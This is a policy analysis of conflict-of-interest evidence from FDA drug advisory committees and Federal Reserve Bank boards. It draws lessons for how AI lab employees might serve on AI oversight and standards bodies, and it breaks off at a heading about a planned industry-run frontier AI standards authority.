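The ties changed the panel's advice but not what happened to the drugs. The FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra in April 2005 despite the favourable vote, and Merck never put Vioxx back on sale. The FDA had also classified the meeting as one on general issues, so the 2002 policy on detailed disclosure did not apply to this major drug-safety vote.

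### Four years of votes

Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. He and his colleagues collected transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a company tie. People with ties accounted for 28 percent of all appearances by members and consultants, but only 1 percent of members' appearances ended in recusal.

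The team then looked at 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a product. Removing everyone with a company tie would not have reversed any result, but it would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Much of that difference is arithmetic, because many of the votes were unanimously in favour, and taking three people out of a 12–0 vote shrinks the margin to nine whatever their motives.

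A better test compares members at the same meeting, since they have all seen the same evidence. Members with any tie were 10 percent more likely than their colleagues to support the drug. Those with ties to a competitor were 20 percent more likely to support it, although its success might hurt the company that paid them. Those with ties to the sponsor appeared less likely to support it, but this estimate rests on only 11 meetings and is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

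Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the members with the most serious ties to sponsors, and that any tie may be a sign of a friendly attitude to the industry. Another possibility is that a competitor with a similar drug in trials would welcome a lenient precedent. If attitude explains the votes, making members sell their shares would not change how they vote.

### A tie to one company or to several

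Pham-Kanter (2014) studied a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. Her results are odds ratios that compare members who have a given tie with members who have none. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The ranges below are rough 95 percent intervals calculated from her published p-values.

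| Tie | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.77 to 1.75 |
| Seat on the sponsor's advisory board only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 |

If members without ties split evenly, an odds ratio of 1.49 means about 60 percent of those with ties only to the sponsor would vote yes. For members who sat only on the sponsor's advisory board, the figure would be about 83 percent. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a press release about the study, adds that members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone were also more likely to vote in its favour. Members who received speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties.

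The last finding makes sense if a doctor whom several companies want to hire has little to lose by annoying any one of them. But the ranges for the first two rows overlap so much that the study does not clearly show a difference between exclusive and shared ties. The evidence that exclusive ties are associated with favourable votes is stronger than the evidence that shared ties are harmless. The range for advisory boards is also very wide, presumably because few members held such seats.

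Members' favorable views could also lead to their company ties, since companies invite doctors onto their advisory boards partly because those doctors already think well of their products. Pham-Kanter's statistical models adjusted for other differences between the votes, but no model can fully separate this effect from any influence the ties have on members' views.

A lab employee resembles the members with exclusive ties. An engineer at Anthropic, for example, depends on one company for her salary and promotion, and probably for most of her savings. She can't balance that with equal fees from OpenAI and Google, as a consultant might. Her tie is stronger than almost any in the FDA data, because drug-company employees don't have votes on these committees. The effect for her could therefore be larger than 10 percentage points, though nobody has measured it. As with the FDA members, the tie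 itself may not explain how she votes, since people often choose a lab whose views on AI they already share.

A bias of this size matters more when more members have it. Two members who are each 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes add an average of 0.2 votes to the total, which rarely changes the result. This helps reconcile the Vioxx case, where nearly a third of the panel had ties and the vote was close, with Lurie's finding that no vote's result would have changed.

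### Do the ties stand in for expertise?

Companies want to hire the people who know most about a disease, so committee members with industry ties may also have more relevant expertise. For this reason, Kyle and Camara collected members' degrees, ages, specialities and publications for *Experts and Financial Ties*. If the best-informed members vote differently from the others, researchers who leave out expertise could mistake the effect of knowledge for bias.

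Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members who had conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those who had conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. Expertise and other personal characteristics predicted votes better than either measure of conflict did.

*FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015), an earlier report by the same two researchers, compared members' votes with the FDA's final decisions. Members with ties were about 40 percent less likely than others to oppose a drug that the FDA went on to approve. The report treats this as a sign of good judgment, but a member who always voted yes would never oppose an approved drug either, so the result could reflect leniency instead. The FDA's decision is also a poor benchmark because the agency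 has usually heard the committee's advice before deciding.

Golec and Cooper wrote the report for a law-and-economics institute whose board of overseers, which reviews its reports, included an assistant general counsel of Pfizer. Lurie's employer had campaigned on the opposite side. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to treat researchers who study conflicts of interest with the same caution as the committee members they study.

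Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' ties affect their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for people who speak in the public part of a meeting. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. This is unsurprising, since companies often pay for sympathetic patients to travel to the meeting, and speakers don't have to disclose their ties.

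### What stricter rules cost

Congress tightened the rules in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The U.S. Code version, *Conflicts of interest* (2011), barred members from taking part in matters that could affect their finances, unless the FDA decided a waiver was necessary to give the committee "essential expertise". It also capped the share of seats that people with waivers could fill, and by 2012 the cap had fallen to 75 percent of the 2007 rate. If waivers had covered 20 percent of seats in 2007, they could cover only 15 percent in 2012.

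Congress removed this ban and the cap effective October 2012, leaving the ordinary federal waiver law in place, but kept the requirement to publish waivers. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* now normally requires the FDA to post the type and size of the member's interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. By contrast, the public has to request the waivers of most federal advisers.

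Several of the studies in Gentilini's review suggest that ties became less common after 2007. But Golec and Cooper cite the head of the FDA's drug centre, who said in 2011 that the near-ban had made it hard to fill vacancies with experienced people. The FDA still has vacancies, and in September 2026 it announced a nationwide search for members in fields from cancer to genetics. Low pay, long briefing papers and public criticism may also put people off, so vacancies alone don't show that the conflict rules are too strict.

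A panel can also lack a crucial specialist even when all its seats are full. In September 2005 a committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest. The panel voted 8–1 for approval. Within weeks, other researchers reanalysed the trial data and found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of death, heart attack and stroke. Its maker later abandoned it. Even a cardiologist with a company tie might have noticed the danger, though it would have been better to have one without a tie.

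Cooper and Golec found that the 2007 act sharply reduced members' average expertise and that votes for approval then increased, though Congress had presumably expected them to fall. Less expert members may find it harder to spot flaws in a company's presentation. However, the study compares the years before and after the law, and the drugs under review may also have changed.

Members have noticed the lack of specialists. In 3D Communications' 2024 survey, *FDA's Use of Advisory Committees*, one former temporary member reported being among the few voters with clinical expertise in the subject. Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* reported that some respondents wanted the FDA to allow experts with conflicts of interest. 3D Communications earns its money by preparing drug companies for these meetings.

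Lurie and colleagues thought the trade-off was avoidable. On seven of the 16 committees they studied, people with ties made up 20 percent or less of appearances. This shows that some fields have enough independent experts, but a committee on reproductive health draws on a far larger pool than a committee on dangerous AI capabilities would.

### Payments after the vote

A company can also reward a member after her service ends. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 66 of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drug approvals later received money from drug companies. The figures come from a 2018 investigation by *Science* magazine, which found that 40 of the physicians had received more than $10,000 each from the makers of drugs they had reviewed or from competitors. Conflict-of-interest rules cover interests a member already has and jobs she is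 negotiating, but not fees a company might offer later.

These numbers don't show that anyone voted in the hope of being paid. The investigation had no comparison group, and companies would have hired many of these specialists anyway. A useful test would be whether a drug's maker later paid more to members who voted for it than to those who voted against it. It would make sense to collect such data on AI bodies from the start, because a single job offer from a lab can be worth millions of dollars.

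### Patients, consumers and their funders

Patient and consumer representatives seldom take money directly from drug companies, but the groups they lead often do. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026; Kanter is the same researcher as Pham-Kanter) covers 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group with drug-company funding. At 11 percent, the sponsor of the drug under review was one of the funders.

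Federal ethics law does not treat such a tie as a conflict that requires recusal. If the tie could still make a member look partial, the FDA can issue a separate kind of permission. The agency granted these permissions at 27 percent of meetings and has never published them, although it must publish the ordinary waivers. Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common the ties are but did not test whether the funding affected votes.

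### The FDA's limits on company employees

In April 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced limits on company employees serving on the agency's committees. The FDA said that their membership "represents a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans". The limits did not apply to representatives whom the law requires, and the FDA allowed rare exceptions when only a company employee had the necessary expertise. Employees could still attend meetings and present their views.

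The policy could have had little effect on votes, because the industry representatives could not vote. One expert told Inside Health Policy that it was close to existing practice and amounted to "an announcement of nothing" (*In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts*, 2025). Another researcher feared that it might open seats to less qualified people who agreed with the administration. Later in 2025 the FDA also held several "expert panels" outside the formal committee system, on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy. Strict committee rules achieve little if the FDA can put the same questions to panels that the rules don't cover.

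A July 2026 meeting gave some support to the second researcher's fear. The FDA convened a panel on peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel would include people who promoted the drugs (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

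Barring drug-company employees from a committee does not exclude people who are already enthusiastic about a drug. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* calls a member's strong prior convictions "intellectual bias" and treats it separately from financial conflicts. Any panel of experts will have some intellectual bias. It becomes a problem when whoever picks the members knows what they will say, and a declaration of interests does not reveal that.

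The agency may also be losing interest in outside advice. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In March 2026 an unnamed senior FDA official called the committees "costly" and "slow", according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Advisory Committees Remain Essential in an Era of Complex Medicines* (2026). By December 2026 the FDA had another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, according to Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (2026).

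### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He said conflicts of interest had plagued the committee. Two months later, a study by Kanter and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA showed that the share of members who reported a conflict had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Five percent of 17 members is less than one person, and recusal would normally be enough to deal with one person's conflict.

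Reported ties may be incomplete. In 2009, a federal inspector general found at least one omission in 97 percent of the disclosure forms from the CDC's outside advisers. That was a reason to check the forms, which would have been much less disruptive than dismissing everyone. The 2009 finding also can't justify a claim about the 2025 members without evidence about them.

At least two of Kennedy's replacements, Martin Kulldorff and Robert Malone, had worked as expert witnesses for people suing the vaccine maker Merck. An expert paid by a company's opponents also has a conflict of interest, though it would bias him against the company. For AI bodies, the equivalent would be a member who earns money from lawsuits against labs.

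The case is a warning to anyone who wants tougher conflict rules for AI, because a politician can cite conflicts of interest to remove experts whose advice he dislikes. The accusation is easier to make when few people know the facts. Published declarations help protect honest members, and in this case they allowed outsiders to compare Kennedy's claim with the record.

### Europe's graded rules

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, bases its restrictions on the type of interest and the task. Working for a drug company, consulting for one and owning shares in one are direct interests. Running a company's clinical trial and working for an institution with a company grant are indirect interests. A current company employee can't take part in the agency's assessments, and a committee member can't own drug-company shares. Most restrictions on former consultants end after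 three years, but somebody who led the development of a drug can never help to assess it.

The agency can still hear an expert with a disqualifying interest as an "expert witness", who answers questions but takes no part in the conclusions. This role would have suited the cardiologist missing from the muraglitazar case. Every expert's declaration is public, so a company or a patient can look up who assessed a drug and object.

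In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal to authorize Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, because an expert in the group that the European Medicines Agency consulted had ties to a rival product. The procedure left reasonable doubt about his impartiality, and that was enough for the court without proof that he had acted unfairly. By the same standard, a Google employee should not help decide whether OpenAI may release a model.

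### What carries over to AI

Drug committees mostly judge one product at a time, while most AI bodies write guidance for every lab. The FDA also holds meetings on general issues, which are more like the work of an AI standards committee, but Lurie and colleagues left them out of the voting analysis because no product was put to a vote. The best voting evidence therefore comes from the less similar product meetings. People with ties made up 34 percent of appearances at the general meetings, against 23 percent at product meetings, and no details were disclosed for 60 percent of the conflicts, against 14 percent.

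The direction of the bias may differ too. The sponsor of a drug wants it approved and competitors may want it rejected, so members' ties can partly cancel out. But a rule that requires every lab to delay releases would burden all of them, and employees of rival labs could easily agree to oppose it. Pham-Kanter's finding about shared ties isn't reassuring in that case, because no member would gain from defending the rule.

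The drug evidence applies better when an AI body judges a single model, as the EU's Scientific Panel does when it votes on whether to send an alert about one. The panel already excludes lab employees, but it could question them as the European Medicines Agency questions expert witnesses. A national body that wanted lab staff closer to its work could give them nonvoting seats, as the FDA does for drug companies.

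Drug committees also have an independent check on the evidence, which most AI bodies lack. Before a vote, FDA staff analyse the company's trial data themselves and tell the members where they disagree with its conclusions. A doctor with a tie to the sponsor has to defend her view against that analysis in public. A biased member can defend her view much more easily on an AI committee that relies on a lab's own summary of its tests, and her tie could have a larger effect than any researchers have measured at the FDA.

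## Bankers on the boards of the Federal Reserve Banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gives serving bankers votes on the boards of the institutions that supervise their employers, whereas drug-company employees can speak on FDA committees but can't vote. It consists of the Board of Governors, a federal agency in Washington, and 12 regional Reserve Banks, which lend to commercial banks, process payments and examine many banks on the Board's behalf. Bankers have been directors of the Reserve Banks since 1914, so researchers have far more data on them than on lab employees with seats on AI bodies.

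### Nine directors in three classes

Each Reserve Bank is a corporation whose shares belong to its member commercial banks. Nationally chartered banks must join, and state-chartered banks may. Unlike ordinary stock, the shares can't be sold and pay only a limited dividend, but they let members vote for six of the nine directors, according to GAO's *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011).

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
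|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Who chooses them | Member banks | Member banks | Board of Governors |
| Whom they represent | Member banks | The public | The public |
| May they work for a bank? | Yes | No | No |
| May they own bank shares? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do they help choose the Reserve Bank's president? | Not since 2010 | Yes, with a few exceptions | Yes |

The Board of Governors sorts the member banks into small, medium and large groups, and each group elects one Class A and one Class B director. This stops the largest banks from taking every elected seat. Directors serve three-year terms, normally no more than two, and the Board picks each chair from the Class C directors.

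The directors approve the Reserve Bank's budget, oversee its audits and recommend the interest rate at which it lends to banks. They also tell the Reserve Bank's president about business conditions in their district. The president takes part in setting national interest rates, so the directors can influence monetary policy without voting on it.

### Why Congress gave bankers seats

In 1913 many bankers wanted a central bank they would run themselves, while populists in Congress wanted the government to control it. The Federal Reserve Act was a compromise that put a public board in Washington above regional banks funded by their member banks, and mixed bankers with other local people on the regional boards.

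The bankers had useful knowledge as well as capital. An early Reserve Bank lent mainly against the debts of local merchants and farmers, and a banker from the same district could judge which of them would repay. Supervision later became a much larger part of the Federal Reserve's work, especially after Congress put bank parent companies under its supervision in 1956. Boards that Congress had designed largely for a lending cooperative thus became the boards of a major regulator.

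### The wall around supervision

The Federal Reserve now tries to keep directors away from the supervision of banks. Its policy bars Reserve Banks from giving any director confidential supervisory information, as the Chicago Fed explains, and excludes all directors from supervisory matters. Class A directors also can't help select or pay the officers who run supervision, according to Federal Reserve Board's *Are the Reserve Banks' boards of directors involved in banking supervision matters?*

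Keeping directors out of bank supervision works partly because other officials can make the decisions. Bank examiners report through the Reserve Bank's president to the Board of Governors in Washington, not to the directors. If a company linked to a director applies to buy a bank, the Board of Governors decides the application itself.

Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, applies to the directors, but the Office of Government Ethics has exempted much of their ordinary work. A banker may vote on the lending rate that her own bank might have to pay, and discuss laws that affect every bank in the district. Without the exemption, Class A directors would have to recuse themselves from much of the work Congress gave them.

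The directors also disclose little. Reserve Banks don't regularly ask them to list their investments. Officials told GAO in 2011 that directors were doing a civic duty and that the Board did not want to burden them. The Reserve Bank of Australia, by contrast, required its board members to declare their material interests every year.

### Friedman and Goldman Sachs

Stephen Friedman became chair of the New York Fed's board in January 2008, as a Class C director representing the public. He was a former chairman of Goldman Sachs and still a director and shareholder. The rules allowed these ties because Goldman was an investment bank outside the Federal Reserve's supervision. On 21 September 2008, during the financial crisis, Goldman became a bank holding company, which made Friedman ineligible for his seat.

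The New York Fed asked the Board for a waiver in October without consulting its own full board. It already had one vacancy and didn't want to search for a chair during a crisis. In November it also learned that it would probably lose its president, Timothy Geithner, to the Treasury. While the request was pending, Friedman acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan, which neither the New York Fed nor the Board knew about. The Board granted the waiver on 21 January 2009. Friedman resigned on 7 May, days after the press reported the purchases.

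There were good reasons for a short waiver, but not for failing to ask about new purchases. Whether Friedman helped Goldman is a separate question. Because of his seat, the Board in Washington had decided Goldman's application itself, and GAO found no evidence that directors of any Reserve Bank took part in decisions on emergency lending. A director of the Minneapolis Fed had a similar problem when Bank of America took over Merrill Lynch, in which he held less than $100,000 of stock. He also got a waiver, but sold the shares anyway.

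Richard Fuld, the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, was a Class B director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York while his firm was collapsing. The New York Fed's leaders feared that a public resignation would alarm the markets and hasten the collapse, but they also feared that recusal would look inadequate. Fuld resigned shortly before Lehman went bankrupt.

### Dimon and JPMorgan Chase

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, was a Class A director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from 2007 to 2012. In March 2008 the New York Fed lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy a failing rival, Bear Stearns. JPMorgan also borrowed from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes and served as a clearing bank for them. The clearing work is poor evidence of favouritism, because only two banks offered the service and the New York Fed used both.

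*Good News for Some Banks* (Adams, 2017) found that Dimon bought more than 860,000 JPMorgan shares while he was a director. He bought 500,000 of them on 16 January 2009 and the rest on 19 and 20 July 2012. The New York Fed's board met twice on 15 January and again on 19 July, but he missed those meetings. Each purchase also came within a week of JPMorgan's quarterly results, when companies usually let their executives trade. The dates alone are therefore weak evidence that he used anything he had learned at the New York Fed.

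In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades made in London. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was then on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Elizabeth Warren, who was running for the Senate, called on him to leave the board, but he served out his term.

### Becker and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2019, Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, joined the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. He left on 10 March 2023, the day the bank failed.

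A Federal Reserve review published the following month found that examiners had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was, and slow to force it to act on the problems they did see. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. These warnings show that the examiners had not kept quiet to please a director, but they could still have hesitated to punish his bank.

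The review blamed a 2018 law that had loosened the rules for banks of this size, and a change in the Federal Reserve's policies that had made examiners less assertive. Signature Bank, which failed two days later, is a rough comparison. Its main federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), has no serving bankers on its board, but it also concluded that it should have acted sooner. Supervisors can evidently be too slow without a banker on the board, so Becker's seat is not needed to explain the slow supervision in San Francisco.

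### Who got the emergency loans

The crisis cases led Congress to order the GAO review. GAO auditors read the minutes of all 12 boards from November 2007 to October 2010, surveyed the directors and interviewed some at each Reserve Bank. They identified at least 18 current and former directors, from nine Reserve Banks, with ties to institutions that had used an emergency programme. Fifteen of the 18 were bankers serving as Class A directors.

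GAO found no systematic bias in favour of these institutions, which had to meet the same published criteria as other borrowers and got the same terms. This is good evidence that Reserve Banks did not lend to their directors' banks on easier conditions, but weaker evidence about how officials designed the programmes. New York Fed staff consulted General Electric when they were planning to support the market for commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies issue to pay their bills. General Electric was one of the largest issuers, and its chief executive was a Class B director.

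New York Fed officials said they would have called General Electric in any case, which is easy to believe. They also argued that section 208 did not apply because the chief executive was speaking for his company, not acting as a director. By this reasoning, an executive can advise on a programme for his company even when he might have to recuse himself as a director. A company could gain more from shaping a programme's terms than from getting special treatment when it applies.

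Connections may have mattered more when officials had more discretion. Under the 2008 bailout, banks applied through their regulators for the Treasury to buy their shares. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura reported in 2012 that politically connected banks, including those with Federal Reserve directorships, were more likely to receive money. The connected recipients later performed worse than the others, which suggests that officials weren't simply choosing sounder banks. But the study combined several kinds of connection, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a Reserve Bank seat.

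### Changes to the rules

Before 2010 all nine directors voted to appoint the Reserve Bank's president, who oversees supervision of member banks. The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the crisis, took that vote away from Class A directors. Member banks still elect three of the six directors who choose the president, although the Board in Washington must approve the choice.

Class A directors can also influence who fills the three Class C seats. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *The Board Can Strengthen Its Processes for Selecting Certain Federal Reserve Bank* (2026) found that nine of the 12 Reserve Banks let Class A directors help recruit or approve candidates for Class C. The Board makes the final appointment, but the practice gives bankers a say in who represents the public and, through those directors, in who becomes the Reserve Bank's president. The Board's secretary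 agreed to reconsider the practice and plans to propose changes by mid-2027.

After the Friedman case, the Board adopted a rule for Class B and C directors whose investments unexpectedly become forbidden. They must sell the investments or resign within 60 days, and they can't do any work as directors in the meantime. The New York Fed created a formal process for waivers, began to record directors' calls to staff, and limited Class A directors to two of the five seats on its audit committee.

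The inspector general found remaining gaps in how the Board checks Class C directors. The Board keeps a list of more than 3,900 supervised institutions, but only one Reserve Bank shows it to candidates before their appointment. Directors who use an investment adviser can rely on the adviser's assurance that they own no prohibited investments. The Board doesn't require them to review their own trades, even though Friedman's purchases were automatic.

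Two proposals in Congress would have gone further, but neither became law. Senator Christopher Dodd proposed in 2009 to end the banks' power to choose directors, and a 2013 bill would have removed bank executives from the boards, as Adams notes. Other people suggested to GAO that the Board could appoint the Class B directors, or add three more public directors to each board. Reserve Bank officials replied that letting Washington appoint most directors would weaken the regions.

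### Share prices when a banker wins a seat

If a seat is worth something to a bank, the bank's share price should rise when one of its bankers wins one. Adams tested this by comparing each company's share price around the election with the price predicted from its past relationship to the market. The shares of companies whose bankers had won seats rose by 0.99 percent more than predicted, or about $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion. The shares of non-bankers' companies fell by 0.57 percent relative to the prediction. Lamont Black and Jennifer Dlugosz later found the same 1 percent effect for banks.

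The rise may mean that investors expected lenient supervision or useful information, or that they took the election as a sign that the bank was well run. Adams found that measures of a bank's reputation explained little of the rise, which is evidence against the last possibility. The effect was larger in New York and during the financial crisis, when both information and leniency would have been especially valuable.

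The method also has weaknesses. Class A and Class B elections usually fall on the same day, so the price movements aren't fully independent, as Adams acknowledges. Only about 32 percent of the Class A elections between 1990 and 2009 were contested. In the rest, investors who followed the nominations would have known the winner in advance, so the price should already have adjusted. The election-day rise could therefore understate the value of a seat, or partly reflect other news.

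### What directors learn

Adams also compared directors' purchases of shares in their own companies, looking at what the same person bought in the same company while on a Reserve Bank board and while off it. Class A directors bought more while on the board, and the market's reaction to their purchases was about 1.3 percentage points larger. She found no such difference for Class B or C directors. Investors evidently thought that a banker on the board knew something valuable, though they could have been wrong.

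The New York Fed's minutes support the idea that bankers valued the information. Adams read the minutes of 263 meetings between 2007 and mid-2013. Board meetings lasted 54 minutes on average, and two officials typically gave reports. Class A directors were more likely to attend during the crisis and when the reports covered the financial sector or the economic outlook. A conscientious director might choose the same meetings, so this pattern doesn't show that Class A directors misused what they heard.

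The inspector general and the Board's staff still disagree about whether directors hear confidential information at briefings before and after the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings. The minutes of one briefing, held the day after a rate meeting, record a discussion of projected inflation. The inspector general thought confidential information could have come up. The Board's secretary replied that the briefings do not disclose any.

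### Enforcement against directors' banks

Lenient supervision would be more serious than an information advantage because it could allow a bank to become unsafe. Adams found that banks were significantly less likely to receive a severe enforcement action from the Federal Reserve while someone from the bank was a director. The reason could be favouritism, but it could also be that member banks elect people from well-run banks, which need less punishment.

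To separate the two, Adams used contested elections to estimate the effect of winning a seat. She found that directors' banks received more enforcement actions, mainly mild ones. She suggests that the banks may take more risks because they expect leniency, and then receive lighter penalties. Closer contact could also help supervisors catch problems before they require a severe penalty. Earlier intervention would be good for the public, but a count of penalties can't distinguish it from leniency.

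### Risk at connected banks

*Is the Fox Guarding the Henhouse?* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2019) looked directly at the risks of 411 listed US banks from 2002 to 2013, rather than at their penalties. It counted a bank as connected if anyone on its board had ever been a Reserve Bank director or served on a Federal Reserve advisory council. Nearly 30 percent of the banks were connected at some point.

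A bank with riskier assets should normally borrow less, so that its shareholders bear more of any loss. Deposit insurance weakens this discipline because, if the bank's loans go bad, shareholders can lose only what they invested and the insurer pays the depositors. Lim and colleagues treated the insurance as a financial option whose value increases with the bank's debt and the volatility of its assets, which let them estimate how much a bank gained by passing risk to the public.

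When a bank gained a connection, it cut its debt by 6.1 percent less in response to a given increase in the riskiness of its assets. Its estimated gain from passing on risk rose by 17.3 percent. When a bank lost a connection, that gain fell by 15.9 percent. Connected banks' lending and bad loans also grew faster, but their depositors did not demand higher interest and their shares did not become more volatile. Lim and colleagues infer that taxpayers were bearing the extra risk.

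The statistical model lets each bank's response to risk vary with its size, deposits and other features, so the baseline for those percentages has little meaning by itself. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their size. The estimates also rely on fewer than 100 cases in which a bank gained a connection, about 3.5 percent of the yearly observations.

These results don't fit the theory that member banks elect directors from the soundest banks, but a different kind of selection could still produce them. A bank counts as gaining a connection when it recruits a former Reserve Bank director, and a bank planning to grow quickly may want prominent people on its board. Its plans to grow would then explain both the recruitment and the risk.

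Lim and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at seven Reserve Bank presidents who retired at or near the maximum age. A retirement on schedule has nothing to do with any one bank's plans, but it ends the president's working relationship with the bankers who served alongside him. The estimated gains at 26 connected banks then fell relative to those at 88 unconnected banks in the same districts, mostly in the second year. This is the best evidence that personal relationships matter, but it comes from few banks, and the connected ones were larger, so the researchers do not claim to have proved the cause.

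If these findings are right, the separation between directors and bank supervision did not work as intended. The directors had no formal power over examiners, and members of the advisory councils had no power over the Reserve Banks, yet the results were similar for both groups.

### When supervisors and bankers change sides

In a 2014 study, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of US bank regulators through their published CVs to test whether supervisors go easy on banks that might hire them. They found that more regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, more should have left when enforcement was weak. Banks seem to want people who understand the rules more when enforcement is intense.

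They also found that more regulators left for the private sector during booms, and that better-educated regulators tended to leave sooner. Even without corruption, agencies may therefore lose skilled examiners just as banks are taking the risks that cause the next crisis.

Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) found that measures of financial firms' risk fell after the firms hired former regulators, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they hired them to evade supervision. Lim and colleagues read both studies as evidence that banks hire former regulators for their skills. Their own results on bankers who had served the Federal Reserve suggest the opposite, even after controlling for the hiring of former regulators. This may be because former examiners bring a bank expertise in risk, while bankers who have served on a Reserve Bank board bring mostly contacts and information.

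In a third study, Lucca, Seru, Trebbi and Sumit Agarwal used a natural experiment. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so both rate the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks under more lenient state regulators were more likely to fail. The researchers found no sign that job prospects explained the leniency, but state supervisors did give more weight to the local economy, and may spare a weak bank because the town depends on its loans.

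### The defence of local knowledge

The Reserve Banks' main argument for their boards is that directors know their districts. The Federal Reserve Board's *Overview* says that directors should help the system understand local conditions and how they affect the national economy. A banker in Kansas may see farmers fall behind on their loans months before it shows up in official statistics. Older studies cited by Adams found that Reserve Bank presidents' votes on interest rates reflected local conditions, and one of the studies attributed this partly to the directors.

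This is a good reason to talk to bankers, but not necessarily to let them help govern a bank supervisor. In 2011 the central banks of Australia, Canada and England reserved no board seats for commercial banks. The Federal Reserve also hears from bankers through its advisory councils. But if Lim and colleagues are right, moving bankers from the boards to the councils would not remove the benefits of being connected to the Federal Reserve.

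The boards' knowledge of the economy is also narrower than the argument suggests. Of the 108 directors in 2010, 82 were the president or chief executive of their organisation, and a board of chief executives would probably notice a shortage of credit sooner than a rise in evictions. Consumer groups and labour had less representation than other interests, which Reserve Bank officials blamed partly on limits on directors' political activity.

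### Separate staff for AI bodies

The Federal Reserve can keep directors out of bank supervision because it employs examiners to do that work and has a Board in Washington to take over awkward cases. Many AI bodies have no such staff and no higher board. The members of a standards committee write the standard themselves, and the UN panel's scientists write its report, so neither body has separate staff to do a recused member's work.

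The EU's arrangement is the closest to the Federal Reserve's. Companies sit on its Advisory Forum, while the Commission's AI Office employs the people who enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission could copy the American restrictions by barring forum members from seeing unpublished test results or taking part in decisions on the hiring and pay of AI Office staff. The state-bank study also suggests rotating testers between labs, or having a second institute repeat some tests, because differences between examiners are easiest to see when they judge the same company.

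AI bodies could adopt other parts of the system without more staff. A 60-day rule would specify in advance what an executive on an oversight body had to do if their cloud-computing company started training frontier models, just as Goldman became a supervised bank during Friedman's term. The body could also log members' calls to its testers, which would cost almost nothing.

A case like Fuld's would be harder to handle. If a safety body called an urgent meeting about a dangerous model and the member from Anthropic stood aside, investors could guess whose model it was, and Anthropic's shares might fall before the testers had confirmed anything. The body could avoid this by excluding all lab employees from meetings about individual models, as the Federal Reserve excludes all its directors from supervisory cases. But it would then need enough independent experts to hold those meetings.

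## Industry-run oversight bodies and the planned frontier AI standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose people already sit on other bodies, plan to set up an oversight body of their own. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that American brokerage firms pay to write and enforce rules for them. A federal agency supervises FINRA, but the labs' version would have no such supervisor.

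### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

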